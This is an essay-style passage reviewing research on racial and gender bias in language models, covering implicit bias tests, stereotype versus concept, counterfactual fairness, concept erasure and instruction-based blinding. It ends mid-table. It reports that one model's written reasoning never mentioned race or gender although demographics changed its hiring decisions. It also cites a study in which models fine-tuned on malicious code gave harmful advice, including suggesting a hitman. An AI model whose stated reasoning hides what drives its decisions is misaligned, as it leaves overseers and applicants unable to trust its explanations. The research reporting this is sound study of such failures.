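Many current models write out intermediate reasoning steps before answering. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated Bai and colleagues' word-labelling test with and without this reasoning. They ran the test 50 times for each of fifteen stereotypes. The table gives the average scores.

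| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini (Google) | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama (Meta) | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The result for Claude is the clearest, because Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off in one model. For GPT they had to compare two different models, and for Llama they could only ask for reasoning in the prompt. The effect was largest for the link between race and guilt, followed by the link between gender and career. There was almost no change for skin tone and body weight. Apsel and Jones suggest that words like "dark" and "thin" have so many uses unrelated to people that a model may not treat the task as being about a social group.

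Apsel and Jones tested whether reasoning weakens all associations of this kind. They used words that are neutral in themselves but tend to appear alongside positive or negative ones. People "cause" damage and "restore" peace, for instance, so "cause" has picked up negative associations and "restore" positive ones. Models showed these associations too, and reasoning did not reduce them. So for GPT and Claude, reasoning seems to have affected social stereotypes in particular.

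A model that treats the two kinds of task differently must be detecting some difference between them. It may recognise that pairing "black" with "guilty" is a judgment about Black people and that it should avoid such judgments. This would be good evidence of a concept that connects what the model has learned about racism with what it is doing. But the model may instead have learned a cruder rule, such as giving balanced answers whenever racial labels appear near words about crime. Or it may recognise the test, which is famous and probably appears many times in its training text. Analysing the reasoning the models wrote might have helped to distinguish these explanations, but Apsel and Jones did not do this.

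### People are inconsistent too

Such gaps alone don't show that models lack the concept of race, because people have them too. Hofmann and colleagues note that most white Americans report positive attitudes towards Black Americans in surveys, yet help to perpetuate racial inequality through choices such as where to live. According to Apsel and Jones, studies have consistently found only weak correlations between people's stated attitudes and their scores on tests of implicit bias. Nobody infers that these people don't know what race is, and we can accuse a manager of hypocrisy about race only if he has the concept.

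Psychologists disagree about what the human test measures. The older view is that it measures attitudes people cannot or will not admit. A view that has gained ground over the past decade is that it mostly measures which things people have often encountered together, whatever they believe about them. This second view fits language models well, since they learn from patterns in text. It also makes the inconsistency less puzzling, because a person can know that a stereotype is false and still have it come to mind. She contradicts herself only if she acts on it.

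Bai and colleagues warn against comparing models' scores directly with people's, because the test for people measures reaction times and the test for models records chosen words. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, avoided this problem by using the same kind of data for both. People and three models had given the first three words that came to mind for about 12,000 cues. Abramski and colleagues linked each cue to its responses in a network and measured how strongly activity starting at a word like "woman" spread to a word like "compassionate". People had stronger gender stereotypes than any of the three models. For ethnicity, both people and models associated "african" with more negative words than most of the alternatives.

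These results make it harder to treat stereotyped associations as a sign that a model lacks a human concept. But the human network pools many people's answers, so it shows what a population associates with a word, not whether any one person's associations conflict with her considered views.

### One concept or several

Models might be inconsistent because they have no concept of race and only respond to particular words. That would explain why small changes in wording matter so much, but it fits less well with the selective effect of reasoning or with the résumé study by Keita and colleagues, in which models could name most groups from a mixture of cues.

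Alternatively, a model may have several partial concepts where a person has one. It might have learned one set of associations for "African American", another for names like Lakisha and a third for the dialect, with only weak links between them. Changing one set would then leave the others unchanged. This would fit Hofmann and colleagues' finding that training on human feedback improved the adjectives for African Americans but not those for dialect speakers. It would also help to explain why Gemma favoured white applicants when given only names and Black applicants when given stated races.

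A model may instead have a single concept that it doesn't always use. A manager who knows what discrimination is may fail to think about it when he is in a hurry, and may change his decision if given time to reflect. The drop in Claude's scores when it reasons looks rather like this. Alignment could make such lapses more likely if it teaches a model to avoid the subject of race, so that it fails to notice race where it matters.

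Several partial concepts of race seem to best explain the evidence from the older models, while the results for GPT and Claude with reasoning suggest that some newer models can connect more of what they have learned. One could test this by giving a reasoning model the dialect task. If reasoning reduced the bias on that task too, the model would probably be linking the dialect to what it has learned about racism. If the bias fell for "Black" but stayed the same for the dialect, the two would look more like separate concepts. Apsel and Jones did not include dialect among the stereotypes they tested.

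Models may apply gender more consistently than race. English frequently marks gender through pronouns, titles and words like "mother", and these cues often appear in the same sentence, so a model has many chances to learn that they are related. Writers mention race less often, and a text in African American English rarely states that its author is Black. If this is right, a model that treats men and women alike whichever cue it sees may still respond differently to a Black applicant's name than to her dialect.

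## Whether a social category can be separated from its stereotypes

Developers who debias a model usually want one of two things. Some want it to keep a category, such as women, but lose the stereotypes, such as the idea that women are bad at mathematics. Others want it to lose the category, so that it can no longer tell an applicant's sex, but keep everything else it has learned. Both aims assume that a category can be separated from what people associate with it.

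The experiments on activations give some reason to doubt that a social category can be separated from its stereotypes. When Nguyen and Tan deleted Gemma's race subspace, for example, the model rejected every job applicant. Better tools might separate the two, but some critics think the difficulty lies in how models learn or in the categories themselves.

### What "nurse" means and what goes with it

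In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, the linguist Resnik (2024) considers three true generalisations about American nurses, which are that they work in healthcare, tend to wear blue at work, and tend to wear dresses on formal occasions. The first follows from what the word "nurse" means, so anyone may rely on it. The second happens to be true, and nobody minds if a hospital visitor uses it to find a nurse. The third also happens to be true, because most nurses are women, but it would be wrong for a party guest to assume that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit.

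In a large body of text, "nurse" appears near "hospital" far more often than near "theater", and especially often in sentences with "she" or "her". The link with hospitals comes from the word's meaning, while the link with women comes from who does the job. Training rewards a model in the same way for predicting either pattern. Resnik concludes that models have no basis for distinguishing between definitions, harmless generalisations and harmful ones.

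Models learn links between words that rarely occur together. One example is *Les Misérables* and the battle of Thermopylae, which are connected by the word "outnumbered". Similarly, a model could link "nurse" to women through words like "caring", even if developers removed every sentence that contained both "nurse" and "she".

Models seem to have some basis for separating definitions from stereotypes, because the two leave different traces in text. Writers often mention male nurses but hardly ever mention nurses who have nothing to do with healthcare. They also complain about the assumption that nurses are women, but not about the assumption that nurses wear blue. A model that predicts such text well probably has to register some of these differences. Resnik admits that he can't prove otherwise, but he puts the burden of proof on his critics. He also wants evidence about a model's representations,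 because a model can answer direct questions well and still have biased associations.

### Whether alignment answers him

Alignment adds information that prediction lacks, since people mark down answers they find demeaning. Resnik replies that this replaces the biases of a great many writers with those of a few raters, whom the developers choose and instruct. Norms also change faster than companies release models. And alignment usually aims for the highest value of

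approval score − β × distance from the original model,

where β sets how heavily training penalises distance. Without the penalty, a model can drift into gibberish that happens to score well. With it, training tends to preserve much of what the model learned from text, including associations that nobody thought to test.

He also cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to write malicious code. The models then gave harmful advice on other subjects, and one suggested that an unhappy spouse hire a hitman. Resnik takes this to show how little anyone knows about the effects of further training. But it may also weaken his argument. Malicious code and contract killing have few words in common, and their connection is that people disapprove of both. If training on one leads a model to recommend the other, the model has apparently learned something about what people find acceptable.

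A model can also label "nurses are women" as a stereotype. Resnik answers that a model may describe the distinction between meaning and stereotype without using it, and points to the dialect results of Hofmann and colleagues. This is a good reason not to trust a model's description of itself. Still, a model that labels stereotypes correctly has some basis for the distinction, even if it doesn't apply it when sorting job applications. Apsel and Jones's results suggest that some models can apply it when they reason first. This leaves a weaker claim than the original, that a model's first associations may mix meaning with stereotype and later steps may only partly correct them.

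Resnik would prefer models that store a word's stable meaning separately from what people merely associate with it. This makes sense for "nurse", whose meaning today has nothing to do with gender. It is much harder to do for "woman" or "Black", because people disagree about which facts belong to the meaning. Haslanger's definition of "woman", for example, includes subordination.

His way of measuring harmful bias runs into the same difficulty. The idea is to compare a model's output with what it would have been without the information it ought not to use:

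harmful bias = *D*(P(output | full input) ‖ P(output | input without group information)).

*D* measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they match. (Resnik prints the reciprocal of *D* but presumably means *D* itself, since the reciprocal would assign infinite bias to a model that ignores the group.) Using the formula requires a version of the application that omits the applicant's sex but is otherwise the same.

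### The same person, but of another sex

The philosopher Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann doubt that this instruction is clear. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), they discuss a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Within departments the gap vanished, because women more often applied to departments with many applicants per place. A standard analysis uses two equations:

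department = *f*(sex)

admission = *g*(sex, department).

To find out whether the university discriminated directly, the analyst holds the department fixed and changes only the applicants' sex. For example, the analyst could suppose that everyone applies to the mathematics department, then compare the results if all applicants report that they are male with the results if all report that they are female. This assumes what statisticians call modularity, meaning that one link in the system can be changed without changing the others.

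Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex works like this. More men than women apply to study mathematics, and people think of it as a subject for men. On their view, such facts are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society. They write that "Math is a male-y thing." If that stopped being true, they argue, the meaning of sex would have changed too, so nobody could assume that sex would affect admissions as it did before.

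They compare sex with being Catholic. We can easily describe one Catholic who rejects the pope's authority. But if no Catholic had ever believed in the pope, the Mass or the resurrection, the religion we know would not exist. These beliefs and practices make up Catholicism, as hydrogen and oxygen make up water, rather than causing it.

Suppose an admissions officer rejects applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it is a different wrong from sexism, because nothing else in society depends on people's earlobes. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that an analysis that isolates sex from its social context leaves out the reason for looking for sex discrimination.

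*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) discusses how this problem arose in *Bostock*, a 2020 US Supreme Court case about an employer who had fired a gay man. The question was whether the employer would have fired him if he had been a woman. Both sides imagined changing his sex and keeping the rest of him the same, but they disagreed about what that meant. The majority kept his attraction to men, and so imagined a woman attracted to men, who would have kept her job. The dissenters kept his being gay, and so imagined a woman attracted to women, who would have lost hers.

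This example suggests that "the same person, but of another sex" has several meanings, which is a less serious problem than having none. The argument is also about society, not directly about activations. A model might well represent sex along directions that researchers could cleanly remove, just as a person can think about a female mathematician without confusion. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument would then imply that the removal took away less than developers supposed, because the practices that make up the category would still shape the rest of the application.

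### What a name swap tests

Most tests of bias in hiring models change the name on an application and keep the rest, as Gao, Jiang and Yan did with names like Emily and Lakisha. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) applied this method to search software, using 60 names in 14 kinds of professional profile. It also tested other edits, such as replacing "Emily" with the invented word "Zephyrox" or "Harvard" with "Stanford", to see whether names matter more than any other change of wording. According to the paper, these comparisons are imperfect because universities also have social associations and an invented word may not look like a name.

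Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument seems to threaten such tests. If names, schools and neighbourhoods partly make up race, an application with only the name changed does not describe the same person with a different race. The usual reply, which Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011, is that the test only needs to change the race the employer perceives. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, criticises other parts of their proposal but accepts this one. The aim is to learn whether Lakisha would have got an interview if the employer had thought she was white, which doesn't require knowing what her life would have been like if she had been white.

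Many complaints of discrimination are about disparate treatment, the US legal term for treating people differently because of characteristics like race or gender. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) describes tests that vary names as attempts to detect it. *What's in a Name?* (2024), which reports such a test of language models, is more cautious and says it measures the effect of names and does not directly measure the effect of race. Weinberger answers that researchers use names like "Lakisha" because they signal race.

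The reply works especially well for models. A human employer who sees the same application twice under different names may remember the first version, but researchers can give a model both versions from the same starting point, as often as they like. Once they have allowed for randomness in its answers, they know whether the name made a difference, though they may still be unsure what the name conveyed.

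*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) challenges the separation of a social category from its stereotypes with a thought experiment. An anthropologist in a society that believes in witches shows people a woman waving a stick and moving her lips. If the woman wears a pointed hat, they see a witch casting a spell, and if she doesn't, they see someone talking to herself. The hat changes what they think she is doing as well as who they think she is. Race can work similarly. In one experiment, people were more likely to regard a push as violent if the person pushing was Black. Other studies found that distinctively Black names made people think of poverty and criminal records.

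Researchers then have to decide whether such beliefs are part of perceiving race or separate factors to exclude. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the decision depends partly on what one considers fair treatment, and that researchers should defend their choice openly. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann goes further, arguing that a causal test alone can't establish discrimination because calling an act discriminatory both describes and condemns it.

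The objection does little to excuse a model that fails a name-swap test. If the model rejected Lakisha because it guessed from her name that she was poor, the employer could hardly defend the decision as one about class, since the name is associated with her race. But a model that passes the test may still treat Black applicants worse in other ways. Mossé and colleagues note that changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university, also changes an applicant's likely race, and may have a different effect from changing "Greg" to "Jamal".

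One proposal is to treat race as a summary of many finer details, much as "red" covers crimson and scarlet. If a bird pecks at anything red, we can say that redness makes it peck without mentioning the shade. Race works as a cause in the same way if different ways of changing it have roughly the same effect. Researchers can test this in a model by changing the name, the university and the stated race one at a time. Gemma would probably do badly on this test, since names and stated races pushed its decisions in opposite directions. If so, race would have no single effect on its decisions that one swap could measure.

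### Which differences to hold fixed

Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann share a mistaken assumption with many of the researchers they criticise, namely that an effect of race must hold everything else equal. He writes the effect on one decision as

effect = *y*(Black, *v*) − *y*(white, *v*′),

where *y* is the decision and *v* and *v*′ are the two people's other traits. A name swap makes *v* and *v*′ identical. But a study can also let them differ as they typically do between the groups, or hold some fixed and let others vary. All of these comparisons are well defined, and they can give different results. When Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Hispanic voters, he found no clear preference for Hispanic candidates with all else equal, but did find one when associated traits varied too.

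An employer could use this idea to design a better test, one that varies names, affiliations and universities of similar quality while holding skills and experience fixed. Varying only the name would miss how the model treats a degree from Howard, and if all the usual differences between groups vary, a gap may partly reflect qualifications that matter for the job. Someone who thinks that past discrimination has affected applicants' experience may still object to holding experience fixed, and no statistical method will settle that disagreement.

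The solution fits race better than gender. Leavitt needs a criterion for group membership that doesn't depend on the associated traits, and for race he uses actual or presumed descent. Biological features could serve as the criterion for sex. But on Haslanger's definition, a woman whose social position was equalised in every respect would no longer be a woman. A test of perceived gender avoids this problem because it requires only that the model classify the applicant as a woman.

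### Revising the typical nurse

Rudolph, Shech and Tamir, in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, suggest that developers think of debiasing as revising a concept's prototype, the set of features that people consider typical. The prototype of an apple might give red a weight of 70%, green 25% and yellow 5%, and a model asked to complete "Apples are the color" might give those words the same probabilities. People who know that men can be nurses may still picture a woman when they think of a nurse, and Rudolph and colleagues want to change this picture.

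A prototype can be biased in three ways. First, it can be false. About 85% of American nurses were women in 2017, so a model that linked nurses with female pronouns 95% of the time would overstate the share of women. Second, it can be true only because of social arrangements that might change, as the 85% figure probably is. Third, it can be true and stable but still unfair to use. Men are taller than women on average, but leaving a woman off a basketball team for that reason is unfair to her, and she may be taller than most of the men.

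In the terms used earlier, a prototype belongs to a thinker's conception and not to the concept's content, so the proposal avoids the dispute between Haslanger and Antony over whether anyone can revise a concept. It also does not require models to have concepts as people do. Rudolph and colleagues mainly aim to change how people think, and they expect models to help because so many people use them. They base this prediction on research about other media and do not test it on language models.

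It is less clear what the revised prototype should be. If developers changed the model's estimate of the share of nurses who are women from 85% to 50%, the model would mislead a hospital planning its recruitment. If they left it at 85% and the model always chose the likelier pronoun, it would write "she" for every unnamed nurse. No single figure works for both describing the workforce and choosing pronouns. The model's output should reflect that most nurses are women without treating a particular nurse as a woman by default, which requires the ability that Resnik doubts models have.

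The philosopher Eleonore Neufeld has suggested changing people's beliefs about causes instead. Defenders of pit bulls, for example, could accept that people link the breed with aggression but blame bad owners rather than the dogs' nature. Rudolph and colleagues see this as an addition to their approach. Neufeld's suggestion seems well suited to nursing, since a model could keep the accurate figure and attribute it to pay, schooling and hiring.

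Developers also need to know which associations make up a stereotype. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, compared two popular tests of gender stereotypes on older models such as BERT, including some already debiased ones. One test dealt mostly with personality traits and the other with behaviour, such as who should wash the dishes. The models' scores on the two tests correlated at only about 0.33, which rose to 0.67 after the researchers corrected faulty items and balanced the topics. A developer who relied on one test might correct a model's associations between gender and personality but miss those between gender and behaviour.

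### Who decides

At present, developers make most of these choices. Rudolph and colleagues note that the main debiasing methods all require someone to specify what needs correcting. Swapping "he" and "she" in the training text, for instance, addresses gender because someone chose to correct for it. Alignment is broader, but raters still follow written rules. Under one set of rules, raters had to penalise stereotypes and other harmful generalisations about groups. The rules did not include a test of whether a generalisation was true, and they left raters to judge what was harmful.

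Only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, so Rudolph and colleagues worry that those companies could gain unusual power over how people think about social groups. But if the companies leave a model uncorrected, its biases spread just as widely. Rudolph and colleagues cite a set of images in which cooking was 33% more likely to involve women than men. A model trained on those images increased the disparity to 68%.

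They do not propose a procedure for making these decisions, but their distinctions suggest where one is most needed. Developers can correct a false figure by looking up the right one, but when a figure is true, developers have to judge when people may rely on it. Knowing more about nursing statistics does not qualify them to judge that. Nurses and women have a better claim to be consulted, though they will not all agree. At the least, a company could publish its rules for raters so that others can object.

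### Removing, keeping or revising the category

An employer who wants a model to ignore race has to say what that includes. Taking the name off Lakisha's application is simple, but if Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, her university, her neighbourhood and the clubs she belonged to may be part of what makes her Black in the eyes of her society. Removing only the name would then leave much of the category in place, while removing the rest would also remove some of her qualifications. Removing the name may still be worth doing, since it prevents decisions based on the name alone, but it is no reason to stop testing the model.

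It is also doubtful that developers should try to delete a stereotype while keeping the category. A person or model that did not know that people regard mathematics as a male subject would be missing part of what gender involves. Developers have more reason to stop a model from acting on a stereotype than to make it forget the stereotype. Resnik's argument implies that a model can condemn a stereotype when asked and still act on it, so developers have to check its decisions, and preferably its activations too.

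Revising a model's associations is most useful where they are false or exaggerated, as when the model always refers to a nurse as "she". Revision does not change the society that produced those associations. A model that no longer associated mathematics with men might assess a female applicant more fairly, but she could still join a department where almost everyone else was a man.

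## The case for keeping race and gender out of a model's decisions

Revising a model's associations is difficult, so an employer might prefer the simpler aim of keeping race and gender out of the model's decisions entirely. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness, or fairness through blindness.

### Equal treatment

The main argument is that an applicant's race has no bearing on how well she would do the job. If Emily and Lakisha have the same record, they should get the same answer, and an employer who favours either one wrongs the other. People can accept this principle without agreeing about what race is.

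*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) connects keeping race and gender out of decisions with the blindfold on statues of Justice and with the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance". Rawls held that people can make fair decisions only if they do not know their own ethnicity, gender or talents. The blindfold matters because people are bad at disregarding what they know. Research on hindsight bias shows that people who have learned a fact cannot accurately estimate what they would have thought without it, even when told to overcome the bias. A manager who has seen Lakisha's name may therefore be unable to judge her as if he had not, even if he sincerely tries.

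Unawareness is also easy to test in a model, since swapping the name shows whether it changed a particular decision. An employer could show a rejected applicant what the model would have answered if her name had been Emily.

US law gives employers another reason, since it forbids them to treat applicants differently because of race or sex. Lenders face similar limits. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) mentions steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minority groups towards worse credit offers. An employer who keeps race out of a decision has a straightforward answer to the charge of deciding by race, but one whose model takes race into account, even to correct a bias, has to explain why that use is acceptable.

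Gemma and GPT-4 both treated Black people better when the prompt stated their race than when it only hinted at it, so an employer has little reason to trust such models to use race wisely.

### What an intervention presumes

This argument concerns what a decision should not depend on. It does not explain how to achieve that with a model trained on a great deal of text about race. People who try might assume that the model has no concept of race, that developers can remove the concept, or that the model can ignore it when instructed to.

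The presumption that models lack the categories of race and gender is hard to defend. In the résumé study by Keita and colleagues, models named most groups almost perfectly from a few cues. Bender and Koller deny that a system can learn meaning from text alone, but they do not infer that its decisions will be fair. That inference would fail because a filter that rejects applications by name can discriminate without understanding race or gender. People who design fairness interventions tend to assume that models do have these categories. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026), for example, starts from the observation that models often encode gender and race.

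An employer who thinks a model cannot discriminate because nobody told it anyone's race is assuming that the model lacks a fact about each applicant, such as Lakisha's race. A model could lack that fact and still have the concept of race. Deleting names from applications relies on the same assumption, so it works only if nothing else in the application reveals the applicant's race.

Editing a model's activations, as Nguyen and Tan do by averaging over a race subspace, works only if developers can find the model's representation of race or gender and remove it without damaging what the model needs. An instruction such as "do not discriminate" works only if the model can ignore information it has. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, make a similar distinction between telling a model not to use demographic information and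 removing its ability to represent it.

Some interventions do not depend on these presumptions because they target stereotypes rather than the category itself. In *Acmite*, Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 4,000 descriptions of gender stereotypes, such as the idea that women lack technical competence. They trained a small add-on so that putting a stereotype in the prompt would change the model's predictions as little as possible. On a test where 50% means no preference for stereotypical sentences, the add-on lowered one model's score from 59.1% to 55.6%. Another model, before any treatment, showed almost no bias when it answered questions about ambiguous situations but preferred the stereotypical sentence 57.5% of the time. Such training may weaken a stereotype without keeping gender out of the model's decisions.

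### Withholding the category

Other information about a person can reveal a category that nobody mentions, which Dwork and colleagues call redundant encoding. They cite a study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male Facebook friends, so deleting his own answer would not have hidden it. A company may use a stand-in for race without realising it, and can discriminate just as effectively that way as by using race itself. The best-known example of a stand-in is in redlining, where lenders refused to serve certain neighbourhoods, generally because the residents were poor or people of colour.

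Karvonen and Marks found something similar in language models. They added a line to anonymised résumés saying that the applicant was an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly white (Georgetown or Emory). Models favoured the applicants linked to the historically Black colleges. A college also suggests prestige and region, so this doesn't prove that the models inferred race. But Karvonen and Marks also used an unrelated set of texts to find a race direction in the activations, and the gap shrank when they neutralised it, so race was probably at least part of the explanation.

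Dwork and colleagues propose a rule about how to treat similar people, which does not depend on hiding anything. Someone first specifies *d*(*x*, *y*), a number between 0 and 1 for how different two people are with respect to the task. A decision procedure *M*, which may be partly random, is fair if for every pair of people

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*),

where *D* is the difference between their chances. If Emily and Lakisha are 0.05 apart and Emily has a 60% chance of an interview, Lakisha's chance must be between 55% and 65%. The rule limits the result whatever details the procedure relies on, so a stand-in for race cannot get round it.

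Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that measuring similarity is the hard part. They want the measure to be public so that people can dispute it, and they expect that comparing people from different groups may require human insight. Someone would have to decide, for example, how a degree from Howard compares with one from Georgetown. Doing that well is difficult without knowing something about race, which is one reason other researchers want models to have difference awareness.

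### Removing a gender direction

Early attempts to remove a category used word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. In 2016, the embeddings in common use completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, proposed a way to correct them. They measured the gender bias of a word *w* as

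bias(*w*) = *w* · (*he* − *she*),

which is positive if the word's numbers point towards "he" and negative if they point towards "she". They then set this component to zero for every word that does not have a gender by definition. "Nurse" lost its lean towards "she", while "mother" and "queen" kept theirs. They also made each neutral word equally close to both members of dozens of gendered pairs.

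Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the bias survived the correction. They took the 500 words with the strongest male bias and the 500 with the strongest female bias and used a standard procedure to sort them into two clusters by similarity. The clusters matched the original bias for 99.9% of the words before the correction and 92.5% after. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A classifier trained on 1,000 biased words could predict the original bias of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy, down from 98% before the correction.

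Gonen and Goldberg warn that a résumé-screening program given no information about gender could still learn from such words to prefer men. Their experiments show that a direction can be a good way to measure gender without being the only place where a system stores it, but not how well one can edit a modern language model, which computes new activations for each sentence.

### Linear erasure and its cost

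Later methods come with proofs. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that a linear classifier can do no better than a fixed guess at someone's group exactly when all the groups have the same average activations. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations. If the averages are equal, the average sum is the same for every group, whatever the weights. Their method equalises the averages with the smallest possible change. It replaces the activations *x* with

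*x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − average of *x*).

Here *W* rescales the activations so they vary equally in all directions, *P* picks out the part that correlates with the category, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. Belrose and colleagues edit a whole language model by repeating the procedure at each layer in turn.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose that after erasure an activation is always 0 for men and is 1 or −1, equally often, for women. Both groups average 0, but anyone who checks whether the activation is 0 can tell them apart. The later layers of a neural network could learn to make this check.

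Equalising averages can also conflict with the task. Suppose that 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants have a required licence, and that a model encodes having the licence as 1 and lacking it as 0. The average is then 0.6 for white applicants and 0.4 for Black applicants. If the model also has a number for race, erasure can use that number to add 0.2 to every Black applicant's licence value, which equalises the averages. Before this edit, every applicant with a licence had a value of 1. Afterwards, Black applicants with a licence have 1.2 and white applicants with a licence still have 1, so the value differs by race among equally qualified people.

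He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a general version of this result. When a category is statistically linked to the task label, equalising the overall averages must either destroy the linear information about the task or leave the category detectable among people with the same label. They found such remaining traces of the category in image models, using face photographs and chest X-rays, but did not test language models. Their method equalises the averages only among people with the same task label. In the example, it would leave the licence number unchanged, so someone who saw it could still guess an applicant's race slightly better than chance.

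The choice between the two methods depends on what the employer objects to. An employer who wants no statistical link between race and the model's decisions has a reason to equalise the overall averages. The argument from equal treatment concerns people with the same qualifications, so it supports the narrower method.

### Editing activations under realistic conditions

Karvonen and Marks compared editing a model's activations with giving it instructions, in conditions closer to real hiring. In simple tests, a warning against bias brought the gap between groups close to zero. When they added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the same warnings no longer worked reliably. Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, and wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black and female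 candidates.

Adding details from Meta's careers page increased the racial gap for the open model Mistral Small 24B from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps were about as large after Karvonen and Marks removed Meta's remarks about diversity. Having the commercial models write out their reasoning before answering eliminated the gap, and the instruction to accept only the top 10% brought it back, which an employer could hardly have predicted.

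The written reasoning did not reveal the bias either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent group, and the model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender. An employer who read it would have found only ordinary-sounding reasons, but submitting the same résumé twice, with the apparent group changed, exposed the difference.

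For their alternative, they used a set of artificial texts to find the direction that separates the average activations of two groups. They then moved every application to the midpoint:

new activations = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*.

Here *v* is the list of activations, *u* is the direction, ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is how far *v* lies along *u*, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If Black applicants average 4 along the race direction and white applicants average −2, the edit sets every application's value along that direction to 1. The edit applies to every token and layer, with separate directions for race and gender.

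In four open models, this kept all the gaps below 2.5 points and most of them below 1. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Using the midpoint mattered because removing the component altogether left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

Karvonen and Marks's edit carried over to new kinds of application much better than Nguyen and Tan's did. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and changed one direction per category instead of hundreds, so their edit may have disturbed less of what the models needed.

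But they measured the difference between average interview rates, so a gap below 1 point doesn't show that names stopped affecting individual decisions. They also tested only Black and white candidates and only men and women, mostly without detailed job descriptions.

Karvonen and Marks removed most of the measured effect of race and gender on one kind of decision. They do not claim to have erased the concepts themselves, and they say that an edited model might still encode the fact that people associate nursing with women. Removing the effect may be enough for an employer, but it gives no assurance about other tasks.

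### Erasure without a linear limit

Simai and colleagues try to remove every trace of a category, including traces that linear classifiers miss. One network, the encoder, turns the activations into a new list of numbers, *z*. A second network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activations from *z* together with the category, *c*. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × dependence between *z* and *c*,

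where λ sets the weight of the second term. That term pushes information about the category out of *z*. The first term keeps everything else in, because the decoder receives the category separately and has to get the rest from *z*.

They tested the method on short biographies, aiming to hide a person's gender and preserve their profession. Classifiers given the edited activations from BERT, an older language model, could identify gender only about 56% of the time, close to chance. They could still pick the right profession out of 28 about 74% of the time, compared with 61% when the best earlier method hid gender about as well. These classifiers worked on activations the researchers had extracted, so the test does not show how a language model would make decisions after such an edit.

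The proof that this method can remove a category and keep everything else assumes that the category is statistically independent of everything else. Simai and colleagues call this assumption idealised, though small departures from it did little harm in a simulation. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view of race and gender implies that the assumption is false. Simai and colleagues also write that erasure is "not a fairness guarantee", because a category can be tied to information that the task needs and incomplete erasure can give people a false sense of protection.

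### Asking a model to ignore what it knows

Instructing a model is much easier than editing its activations, and it also works with commercial models whose activations outsiders cannot access. Christian and Mazor tested whether a model told someone's race and gender can answer as it would have without that information. They used 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship, in which yes was always better for the person. Each had eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, making 520 prompts. A ninth version mentioned neither race nor gender and used "they". The decisions came from an Anthropic dataset whose wording had varied with the person's group, so Christian and Mazor rewrote the versions to differ only in the race and gender stated and the grammar these required.

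They tested GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. The measure was the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", which equals

log(P(yes) / P(no)).

A value of 0 means that the two answers are equally likely. Each additional logit multiplies the odds of a yes by about 2.7.

On average, the answers differed from the blinded ones by 1.34 logits for Qwen and 3.85 for GPT-4.1, counting differences in either direction. Shifts of that size change the odds by factors of about 4 and 47. A shift of 3.85 logits would move GPT-4.1 from evenly split to 98% likely to give one of the answers, but if it was almost certain to begin with, the same shift might change nothing an applicant would notice.

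Christian and Mazor then tried several instructions. The table gives the average distance from the blinded answer in logits.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted version placed in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

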